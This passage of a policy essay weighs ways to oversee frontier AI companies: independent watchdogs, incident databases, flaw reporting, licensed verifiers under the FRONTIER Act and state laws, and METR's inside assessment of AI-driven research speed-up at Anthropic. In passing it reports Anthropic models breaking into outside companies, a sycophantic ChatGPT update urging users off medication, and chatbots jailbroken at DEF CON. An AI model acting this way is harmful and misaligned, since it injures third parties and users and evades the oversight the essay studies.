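The assumption of independent mistakes is also hard to satisfy. Suppose that *n* reviewers each give a company a score, and that their errors average out to zero but vary around it with variance *s*². If the errors of any two reviewers have correlation *r*, the variance of the average score is:

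*s*² [*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*]

The formula comes from summing the *n* individual variances and the *n*(*n* − 1) covariances between reviewers, each equal to *rs*², and dividing the total by *n*². Adding reviewers shrinks the second term in the brackets but does not change the first.

| Number of reviewers | Variance if errors are independent | Variance if *r* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *s*² | *s*² |
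| 7 | 0.14*s*² | 0.40*s*² |
| 101 | 0.01*s*² | 0.31*s*² |
| No limit | Approaches 0 | Approaches 0.30*s*² |

With a correlation of 0.3, no crowd can get the variance below 0.3*s*². Seven reviewers with that correlation are worth only two and a half independent ones, and an unlimited number would be worth between three and four.

The 0.3 is an illustration, and the real correlation among people who watch AI companies could be higher or lower. But they are likely to make some of the same mistakes. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers all worked from the same grading sheets, which consisted largely of material published by the companies. Watchers also borrow from one another. The institute took its indicators for safety frameworks, and much of the evidence, from SaferAI, a non-profit that has its own company ratings. For its list of safety research, it drew on AI Lab Watch, a tracker last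 updated in September 2025. Agreement between these groups is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked independently.

Shared documents matter much less for the Stanford index, which measures whether a company has published something. The documents show whether it has, so two careful readers are probably enough.

For questions about what happens inside a company, adding a different kind of evidence helps more than adding readers of the same evidence. Suppose everyone in a very large crowd reads the company's documents, and their errors have a correlation of 0.3. The variance of their average estimate cannot fall below 0.3*s*², however many readers join. If half the crowd instead works from something unrelated, such as tests of the product, and errors have a correlation of 0.3 within each half and none between the halves, the minimum falls to 0.15*s*².

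### AI tools as readers

AI tools could help small watchdogs read more documents. Wan and colleagues tested this on the six companies that had not submitted reports. They built an AI agent on Anthropic's Claude 4 and gave it the same kinds of sources used by their human researchers, who spent weeks on the task.

For an average company, the agent found relevant information that people had missed on 13 of the 100 indicators, and missed information that people had found on 8. It did best on the use and effects of models, where the facts were scattered across many pages. People did better on data and computing power, which usually required reading a few long documents closely. The agent also returned material that looked relevant but wasn't, and it often took an expert to tell the difference.

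The agent was therefore a useful second searcher, but experts still had to check its work. Newer models would probably do better, but watchdogs who all use the same model to read the same documents will share its mistakes, which raises the correlation in the formula. They may also depend on a company they are supposed to watch, as in this test, where Anthropic supplied the model and was one of the six companies under review.

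### Incident databases

Incident databases don't depend on developers for evidence. The AI Incident Database collects cases in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Anyone can submit a report, which goes into a review queue, and editors file reports of the same event under one incident number. Booth (2026), writing in TIME, calls the database a crowd-sourced repository of media reports.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a larger and more automated monitor. Its software searches news articles worldwide for AI incidents and hazards that might have led to one, and groups articles about the same event. In early December 2026 the monitor listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards, while the AI Incident Database had reached number 1,618 at the end of July. Most of the gap probably comes from different rules for what to include.

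Trends are hard to read for the same reason. Atherton (2026) reported in *AI Incident Roundup* that the AI Incident Database added 108 incidents between November 2025 and January 2026. It added 148 between May and July, but Atherton warns in the August 2026 roundup that editors add some events long after they happened. The later batch included older cases, and a cluster from Kosovo shows that one round of collecting can change the totals.

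Booth reports that incidents in the database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the total for 2025 had passed the previous year's by October. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Both can be true, because the press now covers AI far more. Neither figure measures the rate of harm per use. Calculating that would require usage data, which Wan and colleagues found is among the information companies disclose least.

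Databases built on news reports also miss harms that no journalist has covered, including most of what happens inside companies. Dai and colleagues add that the entries describe separate events, often misuse, involving many systems, so they reveal little about how any one model behaves. The databases are more useful as a record of what can go wrong.

Funding is a weak point in the argument that independent watchers are hard to defund. The AI Incident Database appeals for donations and has been seeking its first group of corporate sponsors. It also invites companies that advertise on searches for its name to sponsor it instead. Other watchers would survive if the database closed, but few keep the same records.

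### Flaw reports and bug bounties

People who find a problem before it causes an incident can report it to the developer. Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as any condition or behaviour that lets a system violate a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, whether or not anyone has been harmed. Some companies pay for such reports through bug bounties. In 2021, Twitter invited users to look for harmful biases in its picture-cropping software, according to *WeAudit* (2025).

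Longpre had already called for better reporting by outsiders in a 2025 paper with other colleagues, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. For the new paper, the team compared 12 reporting channels, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Many AI researchers did not know the channels existed or which one to use. Only three accepted anonymous reports. One form run by MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, had 53 fields, while OpenAI's bug-bounty form had seven. Short forms attract more reports but often leave out details the recipient needs, such as the exact model version.

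A greater problem is that the same trick may work on models from several companies, yet Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports of flaws with competitors or make them public. Whoever finds a flaw has to fill in a separate form for each company, and any company they leave out may stay vulnerable.

FLARE-AI, the reporting system that the team built, is meant to fix this. It starts with three yes-or-no questions:

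- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intentions exploit it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

If the answer to the last question is yes, the system directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. Otherwise, the answers determine which questions come next. Only six fields are required. The system then produces a standard machine-readable report, which the reporter can keep or send to several developers, security agencies and incident databases at once.

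The system makes reporting easier, but the recipients still have to check each report and decide whether to act. Security researchers tried early versions on flaws they had already found, and the team used their comments to improve the form. The team has not yet shown that the system leads to more reports or faster repairs.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends a safe harbour for people who test systems in good faith and follow agreed rules, to reduce the legal risk of reporting flaws. It also suggests coordination centres that would let organisations subscribe to the reports they need. Meta, for instance, could receive every report about one of its Llama models.

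### Audits by ordinary users

Bug bounties mostly attract people with technical skills, but people without those skills can be useful testers too. *Who Does What in AI Auditing* (2026) draws on research showing that regular users find failures that experts overlook, especially those that appear only in particular contexts or when people use a system in unexpected ways. *Investigating Youth AI Auditing* (2025) reports that users of image generators often discover harmful biases that expert auditors miss. They may recognise an insulting picture of their own community that a specialist would not have thought to request.

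Some user audits are large events. At the hacker conference DEF CON, more than 2,000 hackers, students and researchers attacked chatbots from companies including Meta, Google and OpenAI, and got some of them to give instructions for illicit behaviour. Other audits are more structured. The WeAudit tool takes people through six activities: exploring a system's output, inspecting it, reflecting on it, reporting a problem, discussing the report and verifying it. Discussion and verification let other people question a report before the developer acts on it.

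User audits also have gaps. *Who Does What in AI Auditing* notes that inventing harmful requests burdens the volunteers. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) adds that audits can miss harms that arise from how a person interacts with a tool that adapts to them. A volunteer who tries a few prompts on a fresh account would not see what the tool tells someone who has confided in it for months.

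Dai and colleagues want to combine the experiences of people like that. Anyone affected by a particular AI system could report a bad experience to an administrator, who would look for patterns and act when enough reports pointed to the same problem. They take the idea partly from the American system for reporting side effects of vaccines. A single report proves little, but officials investigate when a side effect turns up unusually often. Analysis of those reports helped to show that the raised risk of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination was concentrated in younger men.

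Something similar happened informally with ChatGPT in April 2025. An update made it so agreeable that it endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged some users to stop taking their medication. Complaints spread on Twitter, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Around the same time, Reddit users described people close to them developing "spiritual delusions" over weeks of conversation with ChatGPT. According to Dai and colleagues, OpenAI did not respond to those reports in the same way. They suggest that the problem was harder to fix, and that it was easier to see on Twitter than on Reddit how many people had the same complaint.

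A formal reporting system could pick up problems that are less likely to go viral. Reports would still come only from people who noticed a problem and took the trouble to report it, so the number of reports would not show how common the problem was. If the developer ran the system, it could fix flaws directly but might ignore reports or define the problem too narrowly. An outside organisation would be freer to publicise reports, but it would know little about the AI beyond what users had told it and would have to rely on the press or the courts to get anything changed. Dai and colleagues know of no such public system in mainstream use for AI.

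## The case for public authorities and licensed verifiers

Neither embedded evaluators nor independent watchers have legal power over an AI company. They see only what the company publishes or agrees to show them, and they can't make it act on what they find. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, illustrate this with events from the summer of 2026. When Anthropic searched its records after the Hugging Face breach, it discovered that its own models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, which nobody had detected at the time. The break-ins happened because a contractor had accidentally connected a testing environment to the internet.

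Freedman and Hadfield conclude that no independent institution would have discovered what happened at OpenAI or Anthropic if the companies had kept quiet. That conclusion is too strong for OpenAI, because Hugging Face's security team had independently noticed suspicious activity. It is more convincing for Anthropic, since the victims in that case had apparently noticed nothing.

People who share this concern want laws that force companies to accept scrutiny, but they disagree about who should examine them. Some would have governments license private verifiers, while others would give the job to a public authority.

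### How licensed verification would work

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, calls her version of licensing "regulatory markets". Dean Ball, a policy writer who compares the arrangement to bank supervision, calls his "private governance". Fathom, a non-profit that Andrew Freedman co-founded and leads, has turned Ball's version into model legislation, according to LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. LawAI, the Institute for Law and AI, is a legal research organisation and a critic of these proposals. They have most of their machinery in common:

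1. The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a tolerable level of risk, but not how companies should achieve it.
2. Private organisations apply for a licence by explaining how they would check that a developer achieves the outcome. Most of the bills call them independent verification organisations (IVOs).
3. Developers choose a licensed verifier and pay it. Verifiers compete for this business, which should encourage them to invent better tests.
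4. The verifier examines the developer, then certifies it or asks for changes.
5. The government supervises the verifiers and withdraws the licence of any whose work is inadequate.

The proposals differ mainly in why a developer would take part. Hadfield would require developers to buy oversight from a licensed private regulator. Ball would make participation voluntary and protect developers that joined from some lawsuits.

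Supporters of licensed verifiers argue that government agencies understand frontier models less well than the companies do, and that any rules the agencies write will soon be out of date. Freedman said in a statement from Fathom (2026) that trying to write perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work". Under a licensing system, verifiers could change their tests as models improved, without waiting for a legislature. Daniel King, of the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, makes the same case for licensing verifiers instead of putting detailed technical standards into law.

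California has considered a bill along these lines, SB 813, which Fathom sponsored. Under the 2025 version, recorded in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state's attorney general would have designated private certifiers for renewable three-year terms. Applicants would have had to submit a plan for dealing with risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that escape their developer's control. If a certified model later injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise.

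Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, although LawAI describes it as having failed. The signed version, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), is much weaker than the original and lacks its protection from lawsuits. It gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to work out how to designate verifiers. No company has to hire one. If a company does and is sued, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so a developer gains little by volunteering.

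The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls California's law the first of its kind in the nation, but Connecticut had already gone further that spring. LawAI reports that Connecticut's law sets up a multiyear pilot in which the state may approve up to five verifiers, whose certificates will help companies in court but not fully protect them.

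### The FRONTIER Act

The most ambitious proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to license the verifiers. Larger developers would have all the duties of smaller ones, plus others.

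| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year to check compliance with it |
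| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Retain a licensed verifier for continuing assessment |

An auditor would check whether a company follows its own safety framework, while a verifier would have to judge whether the framework, and everything the company does under it, is good enough.

The bill's standard for "good enough" is that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model that helps make a weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

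This is a loose standard. A model with a 1% chance of causing $50 billion of damage has an expected damage of 0.01 × $50 billion = $500 million. On a simple comparison of expected values, it would pass if its expected benefits were greater than that, and a popular commercial product might easily qualify. The bill doesn't specify whose estimate of the benefits counts or how to weigh deaths against profits, so the Under Secretary and the verifiers would have to decide.

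The verifier's access would be much better than the standard it applies. The company would have to give it access to unredacted records, systems and staff whenever it reasonably needed them. The company could impose only narrow security rules, and the verifier would have to describe any serious limit on its work in its report. The verifier would be entitled to roughly the access that METR has at Anthropic's invitation.

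Verifiers would report at least every six months. The government and the company would receive each report at the same time, so the company could not ask for changes before the government saw it. The company would then have 14 days to explain what it would do about the findings, and the verifier would have another seven days to judge whether that was enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The government could read the full text and review redactions that seemed excessive. Breaking these rules could cost a company up to $1 million per violation per day.

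If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary renewed it based on a new finding. The company could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Defying the order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

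The government would have much less power before a danger became imminent. A developer would have to describe how it planned to respond to a verifier's recommendations, but the section on verification doesn't require it to follow them. It could reject them without penalty if it filed its response on time and described its plans honestly. Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps early.

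The bill does improve on existing incident-reporting law. It covers any loss of control of a frontier model, whether or not anyone is hurt, so a developer would probably have to report a breach like the Hugging Face one, which California's SB 53 did not cover.

A verifier could lose its licence for submitting a misleading plan, departing from the plan in ways that damaged its work, losing its independence from the AI industry, or using methods that technology had made obsolete. It could also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. It would have a defence if it had found the problem and recommended adequate corrections that the developer failed to make, which gives verifiers a good reason to report problems in writing.

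Lawsuits would give licensed verifiers much less reason to be careful, because the bill would protect them from claims over catastrophes involving models they had assessed. The only exception would be wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Some protection may be necessary to persuade anyone to do the work, since one successful claim could bankrupt a verifier. But it would leave the threat of losing their licence as verifiers' main incentive to be careful.

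At least one big developer, OpenAI, has endorsed required third-party reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Industry resisted an earlier draft of the measure, and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a complaint about its "aggressive auditing regime".

By the start of December 2026, the bill was still far from becoming law. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that in September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. The Democrats then won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections. In *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*, Keith (2026) expects that in January the Democrat Frank Pallone will take over the main committee handling the bill. If Congress doesn't pass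 the bill before its current term ends that month, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not accepted her changes. Her version would require more incident reporting. It would also require disclosure and audits for companies that use AI to build new models with little human involvement.

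### Should developers choose their verifiers?

LawAI's main objection is that developers would usually select and pay the organisations that certify them. Developers have reason to prefer lenient verifiers, which gives verifiers that depend on their fees a reason to be lenient. Competition, which is supposed to improve the tests, could then make them easier to pass. Researchers have run experiments on this incentive in other industries. It could be especially strong in frontier AI, because very few developers are large enough to need a verifier under the FRONTIER Act, so losing one client might cost a verifier much of its income.

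Supporters answer that a lenient verifier would lose its licence. Fathom wants verifiers to be "accountable for real-world outcomes", but outcomes are a poor test of a verifier when the harm is a rare disaster. Suppose the annual chance of a catastrophe is 0.5% for a developer with a careful verifier and 1% for a developer with a lax one. (Nobody knows the real figures.) A verifier with five clients covers 25 company-years in five years. If the risks are independent, the chance of no catastrophe in that time is 0.995²⁵, or about 88%, for the careful verifier and 0.99²⁵, or about 78%, for the lax one. The lax verifier would probably have as clean a record as the careful one, even though the annual risk at each of its clients was twice as high.

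Under the FRONTIER Act, the government could order an extra assessment to check a verifier's findings without waiting for a catastrophe. If the assessment did not support them, the government could withdraw the verifier's licence. But it would need its own experts to recognise a report that was too favourable to the company.

Conflict-of-interest rules would only partly help. California's SB 813 lets verifiers charge the companies they assess market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The FRONTIER Act has a similar rule for the annual compliance auditor, and also bars the auditor and the developer from holding a financial interest in each other. It leaves the details of the rules for licensed verifiers to the Under Secretary. Neither the California law nor the federal bill stops a developer from replacing a strict verifier with a more lenient one when the contract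 ends.

One remedy would be for the government to assign verifiers to companies and pay them from a levy on the industry. LawAI instead proposes making developers buy liability insurance. An insurer has to pay for harm its customers cause, so it has a reason to inspect them and charge careless ones more. Another post on LawAI's site compares this to fire insurance. A homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours, but ignores that benefit when deciding how much to spend. An insurer that covers most of the neighbourhood takes it into account, because it would have to pay for the neighbours' losses too.

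Insurers may not be able to scrutinize AI companies. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that insurers can't see which models their customers run or whether the claimed safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers never developed a way to verify their customers' precautions. Freedman and Hadfield argue that insurers need independent verification before they can cover frontier AI. If they are right, compulsory insurance would depend on the same verifiers it was meant to replace. An insurer also can't lose more than its policy limit, so it has little financial reason to care how far the cost of a disaster exceeds that limit.

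### Direct supervision by government

A public authority avoids the conflict LawAI describes, because developers don't choose it. In 2025, US senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that developers would have to submit models above a threshold of computing power for testing before putting them on the market.

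Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has moved partway towards this view. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes a June 2026 essay in which he compared frontier models to aircraft and called for regulation like that of the US Federal Aviation Administration. Under his proposal, a model that failed to meet high safety standards would be withheld or withdrawn. A qualified third party would still test models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. So even a system with a strong public authority might leave most of the testing to private specialists.

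The standard objection to direct supervision, that agencies lack expertise and move too slowly, is serious, but it also applies to licensing. Before granting a licence under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would have to find that every part of the applicant's plan was adequate to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. The office would also have to notice when a verifier's methods became obsolete. It could ask panels of outside experts for advice, but officials who couldn't evaluate a frontier model themselves would struggle to judge the verifiers. Licensing reduces the number of experts a government needs, but it will always need some.

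Governments can also be too close to an industry. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would issue emergency orders, and Lau and colleagues describe how the Commerce Department handled a case involving the chipmaker Nvidia. According to The New York Times, its agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a major Nvidia customer suspected of smuggling chips, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The case then went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. Whatever the reason for the transfer, a verifier that refers a dangerous model to the Secretary would depend on the Secretary's willingness to act.

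### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute shows that a government can acquire expertise. It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce and is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its researchers test frontier models, including some unreleased ones, and have found dangerous behaviour in them.

But the institute is not a regulator. It has no legal right to see a model and cannot fine a developer or delay a release. Like METR, it relies on companies to give it access voluntarily. They do so because they value its tests or want good relations with the British government, and they can change their minds, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos 5.1.

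Giving the institute legal powers would solve the problem of access, at least for companies that want to do business in Britain. But if its researchers could impose fines, company staff who now discuss problems freely with them might consult a lawyer first. The institute's informal access is therefore useful, but the public can't rely on it when a company has something to hide.

### The law in December 2026

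Most of the powers that either camp wants do not exist yet. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to providing them, because the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2026.

| Measure | Who examines | What they may see | Penalty for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission's AI Office, or independent experts appointed by the Commission | Documents and information on request; if necessary the model itself, including source code | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
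| California's SB 53 | No required outside examiner; state officials receive reports | Published safety frameworks, model reports, incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | Up to $1 million per violation |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Auditors that the state registers, some of them designated as verifiers, if a company hires one | What the company agrees to show | None for declining an audit |
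| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Published safety plans and incident reports | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |
| White House accord of September 2026 | An external auditor hired by the company | What the company agrees to show | None; the accord is voluntary |

Only the EU has the power to examine a model against the developer's wishes. The Commission can also require a company to restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Its fines can also be much larger. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million, whereas the maximum for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million.

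The American state laws mainly require companies to describe their own precautions. Nolan (2025), in *California governor signs landmark AI safety law*, reports that SB 53 requires major developers to disclose their safety protocols and protects whistleblowers. Most of its provisions took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Recording Law's *California AI Laws and Regulation (2026)* (2026). The state can punish a developer that breaks its published promises, but it has no inspectors to detect a breach. Employees may be the only people who know of one, which makes the whistleblower protection especially important.

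California's newer laws provide for AI auditors but do not require audits. CIO Dive reports that AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. BSA, which represents software companies, called SB 813's framework premature because California did not generally require private companies to have their AI audited. BSA has a point, since the state will be approving verifiers that nobody has to hire. But if the legislature later made audits compulsory, a list of approved auditors would already exist.

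As introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risks from frontier AI. Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and a related Illinois law, SB 315, among the bill's targets. Trahan's rewritten version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one, so states could still demand tougher scrutiny.

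## Can the decisive facts be seen from outside?

The less outsiders can learn on their own, the more the public needs embedded evaluators or legal powers of inspection. Supporters of either measure believe the most important facts are in records that companies don't publish, while those who prefer many independent watchers think public material is enough to hold a company to account.

In November 2026 METR published a study that lets us compare these views on one question, which is how much AI speeds up AI research at Anthropic. Several people had already tried to answer it from outside. The size of the speedup affects how quickly the risks grow, because extreme capabilities could appear suddenly if AI models greatly accelerated the development of their successors.

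### What METR was allowed to see

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, covers work from 12 August to 29 October. The project began before Anthropic agreed to embed METR staff and was separate from that arrangement. The team was equivalent to two and a half full-time staff, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

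Anthropic gave METR unreleased models' scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. It also gave METR figures on computing power, training efficiency, headcount, spending on AI agents and how much code its staff produced. METR read internal surveys and documents about research that models had done on their own, and held about 15 interviews with key staff, which excluded some particularly sensitive topics. Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring this kind of acceleration met METR's team often, collected data for it and commented on its analysis.

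The drawback of that help was that METR got much of its information from a few people at the company under review. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR describing its source of information as "relatively narrow". Anthropic also refused a few data requests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR did not try the unreleased models itself and had not asked to. It relied on the company's scores for them.

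In September, METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, with ten business days of access, and used five tasks to help judge whether Anthropic's research was already dramatically accelerated (METR, 2026). Such a test can show whether a model is able to do difficult research tasks, but METR needed the internal records to judge how much of the company's work the model does and whether the company advances any faster as a result.

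### How to calculate the speed-up

METR's main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index designed by the research group Epoch AI. The index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. The rate of progress is how steeply the scores rise when plotted against the models' dates. The acceleration is the rate after October 2025 divided by the rate before it.

Thomas gives a made-up example in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*. If scores rose by 15 points a year in the first period and 30 in the second, the ratio is 30 ÷ 15 = 2. This means that scores are rising twice as fast, not that the newest model is twice as capable as the older ones.

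METR's ratio was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, meaning that Anthropic made roughly two years of progress in one. But according to Brinsa, the interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty was distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

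The result also depends heavily on the earlier period. If scores rose by 28.5 points in the past year and by 15 points a year in the years before, the ratio would be 1.9. But if those earlier years were unusually slow and the normal rate was 18 points a year, the ratio would be about 1.6. METR gives this as one reason its estimate could be too high. The index also focuses on tasks whose results are easy to check, and Anthropic's models may have improved more on the benchmarks than at real work.

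A single breakthrough could produce the same ratio as a lasting acceleration. In the example, one advance worth 13.5 points on top of the usual 15 would also give 28.5 points in a year, but growth would then fall back to the old rate. Telling the two apart requires looking at later models. METR had scores for three models that the public had never seen, whose training finished between July and October 2026. Those scores made a lasting change look more plausible.

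METR based its overall conclusion on more than the index. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They said they would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

### How much of it is due to AI?

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, but called this estimate highly uncertain. If the pace has doubled and the estimate is right, Anthropic would still be advancing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

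The evidence for the 80% is much weaker than the evidence that progress has sped up. EconoTimes reports that METR had no decisive evidence about the role of AI, and that Anthropic's staff disagreed on it. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR also believes that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025.

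In informal Slack polls, staff gave far higher figures for their own work, estimating on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers little weight because people had made them quickly and individual productivity is different from the pace of the whole company. Both figures can be right. Suppose half the time needed to improve a model is spent on things AI can't shorten, such as waiting for a training run, and AI makes everything else 12 times faster. The work then takes 0.5 + 0.5/12 ≈ 0.54 of the original time, so the company advances only about 1.8 times as fast.

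### What outsiders had expected

Many well-informed people had expected less. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the Hugging Face investigators, had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR also had reasons to doubt a large acceleration. Research usually gets harder as the easy discoveries run out, and earlier progress had depended on more computing power, so other inputs would have to grow a great deal to speed up progress.

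Greenblatt's prediction was probably too low, but METR's study doesn't rule it out. The top of his range equals the lowest figure METR said would not surprise it, and some of the alternative calculations gave even lower figures.

Public data supported more than one conclusion. *METR Time Horizons*, a post by an outside reader of METR's figures, calculated that the length of tasks AI models could complete was growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. But it predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, a training method, took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. By October 2026, METR saw no sign of such a slowdown at Anthropic, though the forecast period had more than a year left.

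Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, looked at revenue instead. Frontier companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in the first part of 2026. Todd attributes much of this apparent acceleration to Anthropic becoming a larger part of the total, since its revenue was growing about tenfold a year while OpenAI's was growing three to four times. If OpenAI grows 3.5 times and Anthropic tenfold, and Anthropic starts with a fifth of their combined revenue, the total grows 0.8 × 3.5 + 0.2 × 10 = 4.8 times. If each starts with half, the total grows 6.75 times, although neither company is growing faster.

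Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, came closest to METR's figure using public information. In July he started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Every economic model he tried implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. However, he assumed that the code was as good as before and no more verbose, and some of his METR colleagues disagreed with him. He also estimated researchers' output, and doubling that may less than double a company's rate of progress.

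Benchmark results for released models gave little warning. Mowshowitz says that someone who looked only at those results could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The unreleased models made that argument much harder to defend.

### What Anthropic had already published

Careful readers of Anthropic's documents could have come much closer to METR's figure. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's assessment, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The card for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR said its figure was higher because it covered newer models Anthropic had not yet released.

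| Estimate | Main evidence | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | Not stated | Speed-up during 2026 | 1.15 to 1.3 |
| Kwa, July | Anthropic's public figure on merged code | Output of each researcher | More than 2 |
| Opus 5.5 system card | Anthropic's internal data | Speed-up at Anthropic | At least 1.5 |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | Anthropic's internal data | Speed-up at Anthropic | 1.7 |
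| METR, index only | Scores of released and unreleased models | Growth in benchmark scores | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, overall judgement | All the evidence it saw | Progress on well-specified tasks | About 2 (1.3 to 3) |

Both system-card figures fall within METR's confidence interval, so eleven weeks of inside access did not produce a clearly different number. This supports the case for relying on public documents.

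But readers of the system cards were accepting figures that Anthropic had calculated from its own data, not observing the company independently. If Anthropic had published nothing, they would have had only indirect signs such as released models, revenue and the amount of code, which suggested different conclusions. Other developers may publish less about their internal research.

### What access added

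The other things METR learned were therefore more valuable than the number itself. METR ruled out training compute as the cause of the acceleration, which an outsider would struggle to do confidently without the company's records. Scores from unreleased models showed that the change was probably more than a single jump. METR also heard that AI still mostly assists researchers and can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model, though staff described early signs that this might change.

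METR could also compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than double. The private version was less definite, as Brinsa describes. There, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators.

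The difference between 1.97 and 2 is negligible, but the public version made the company sound more certain than it was. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Outsiders could not have learned from the public version that the company had expressed more doubt in the private one.

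### When experts disagree with the company

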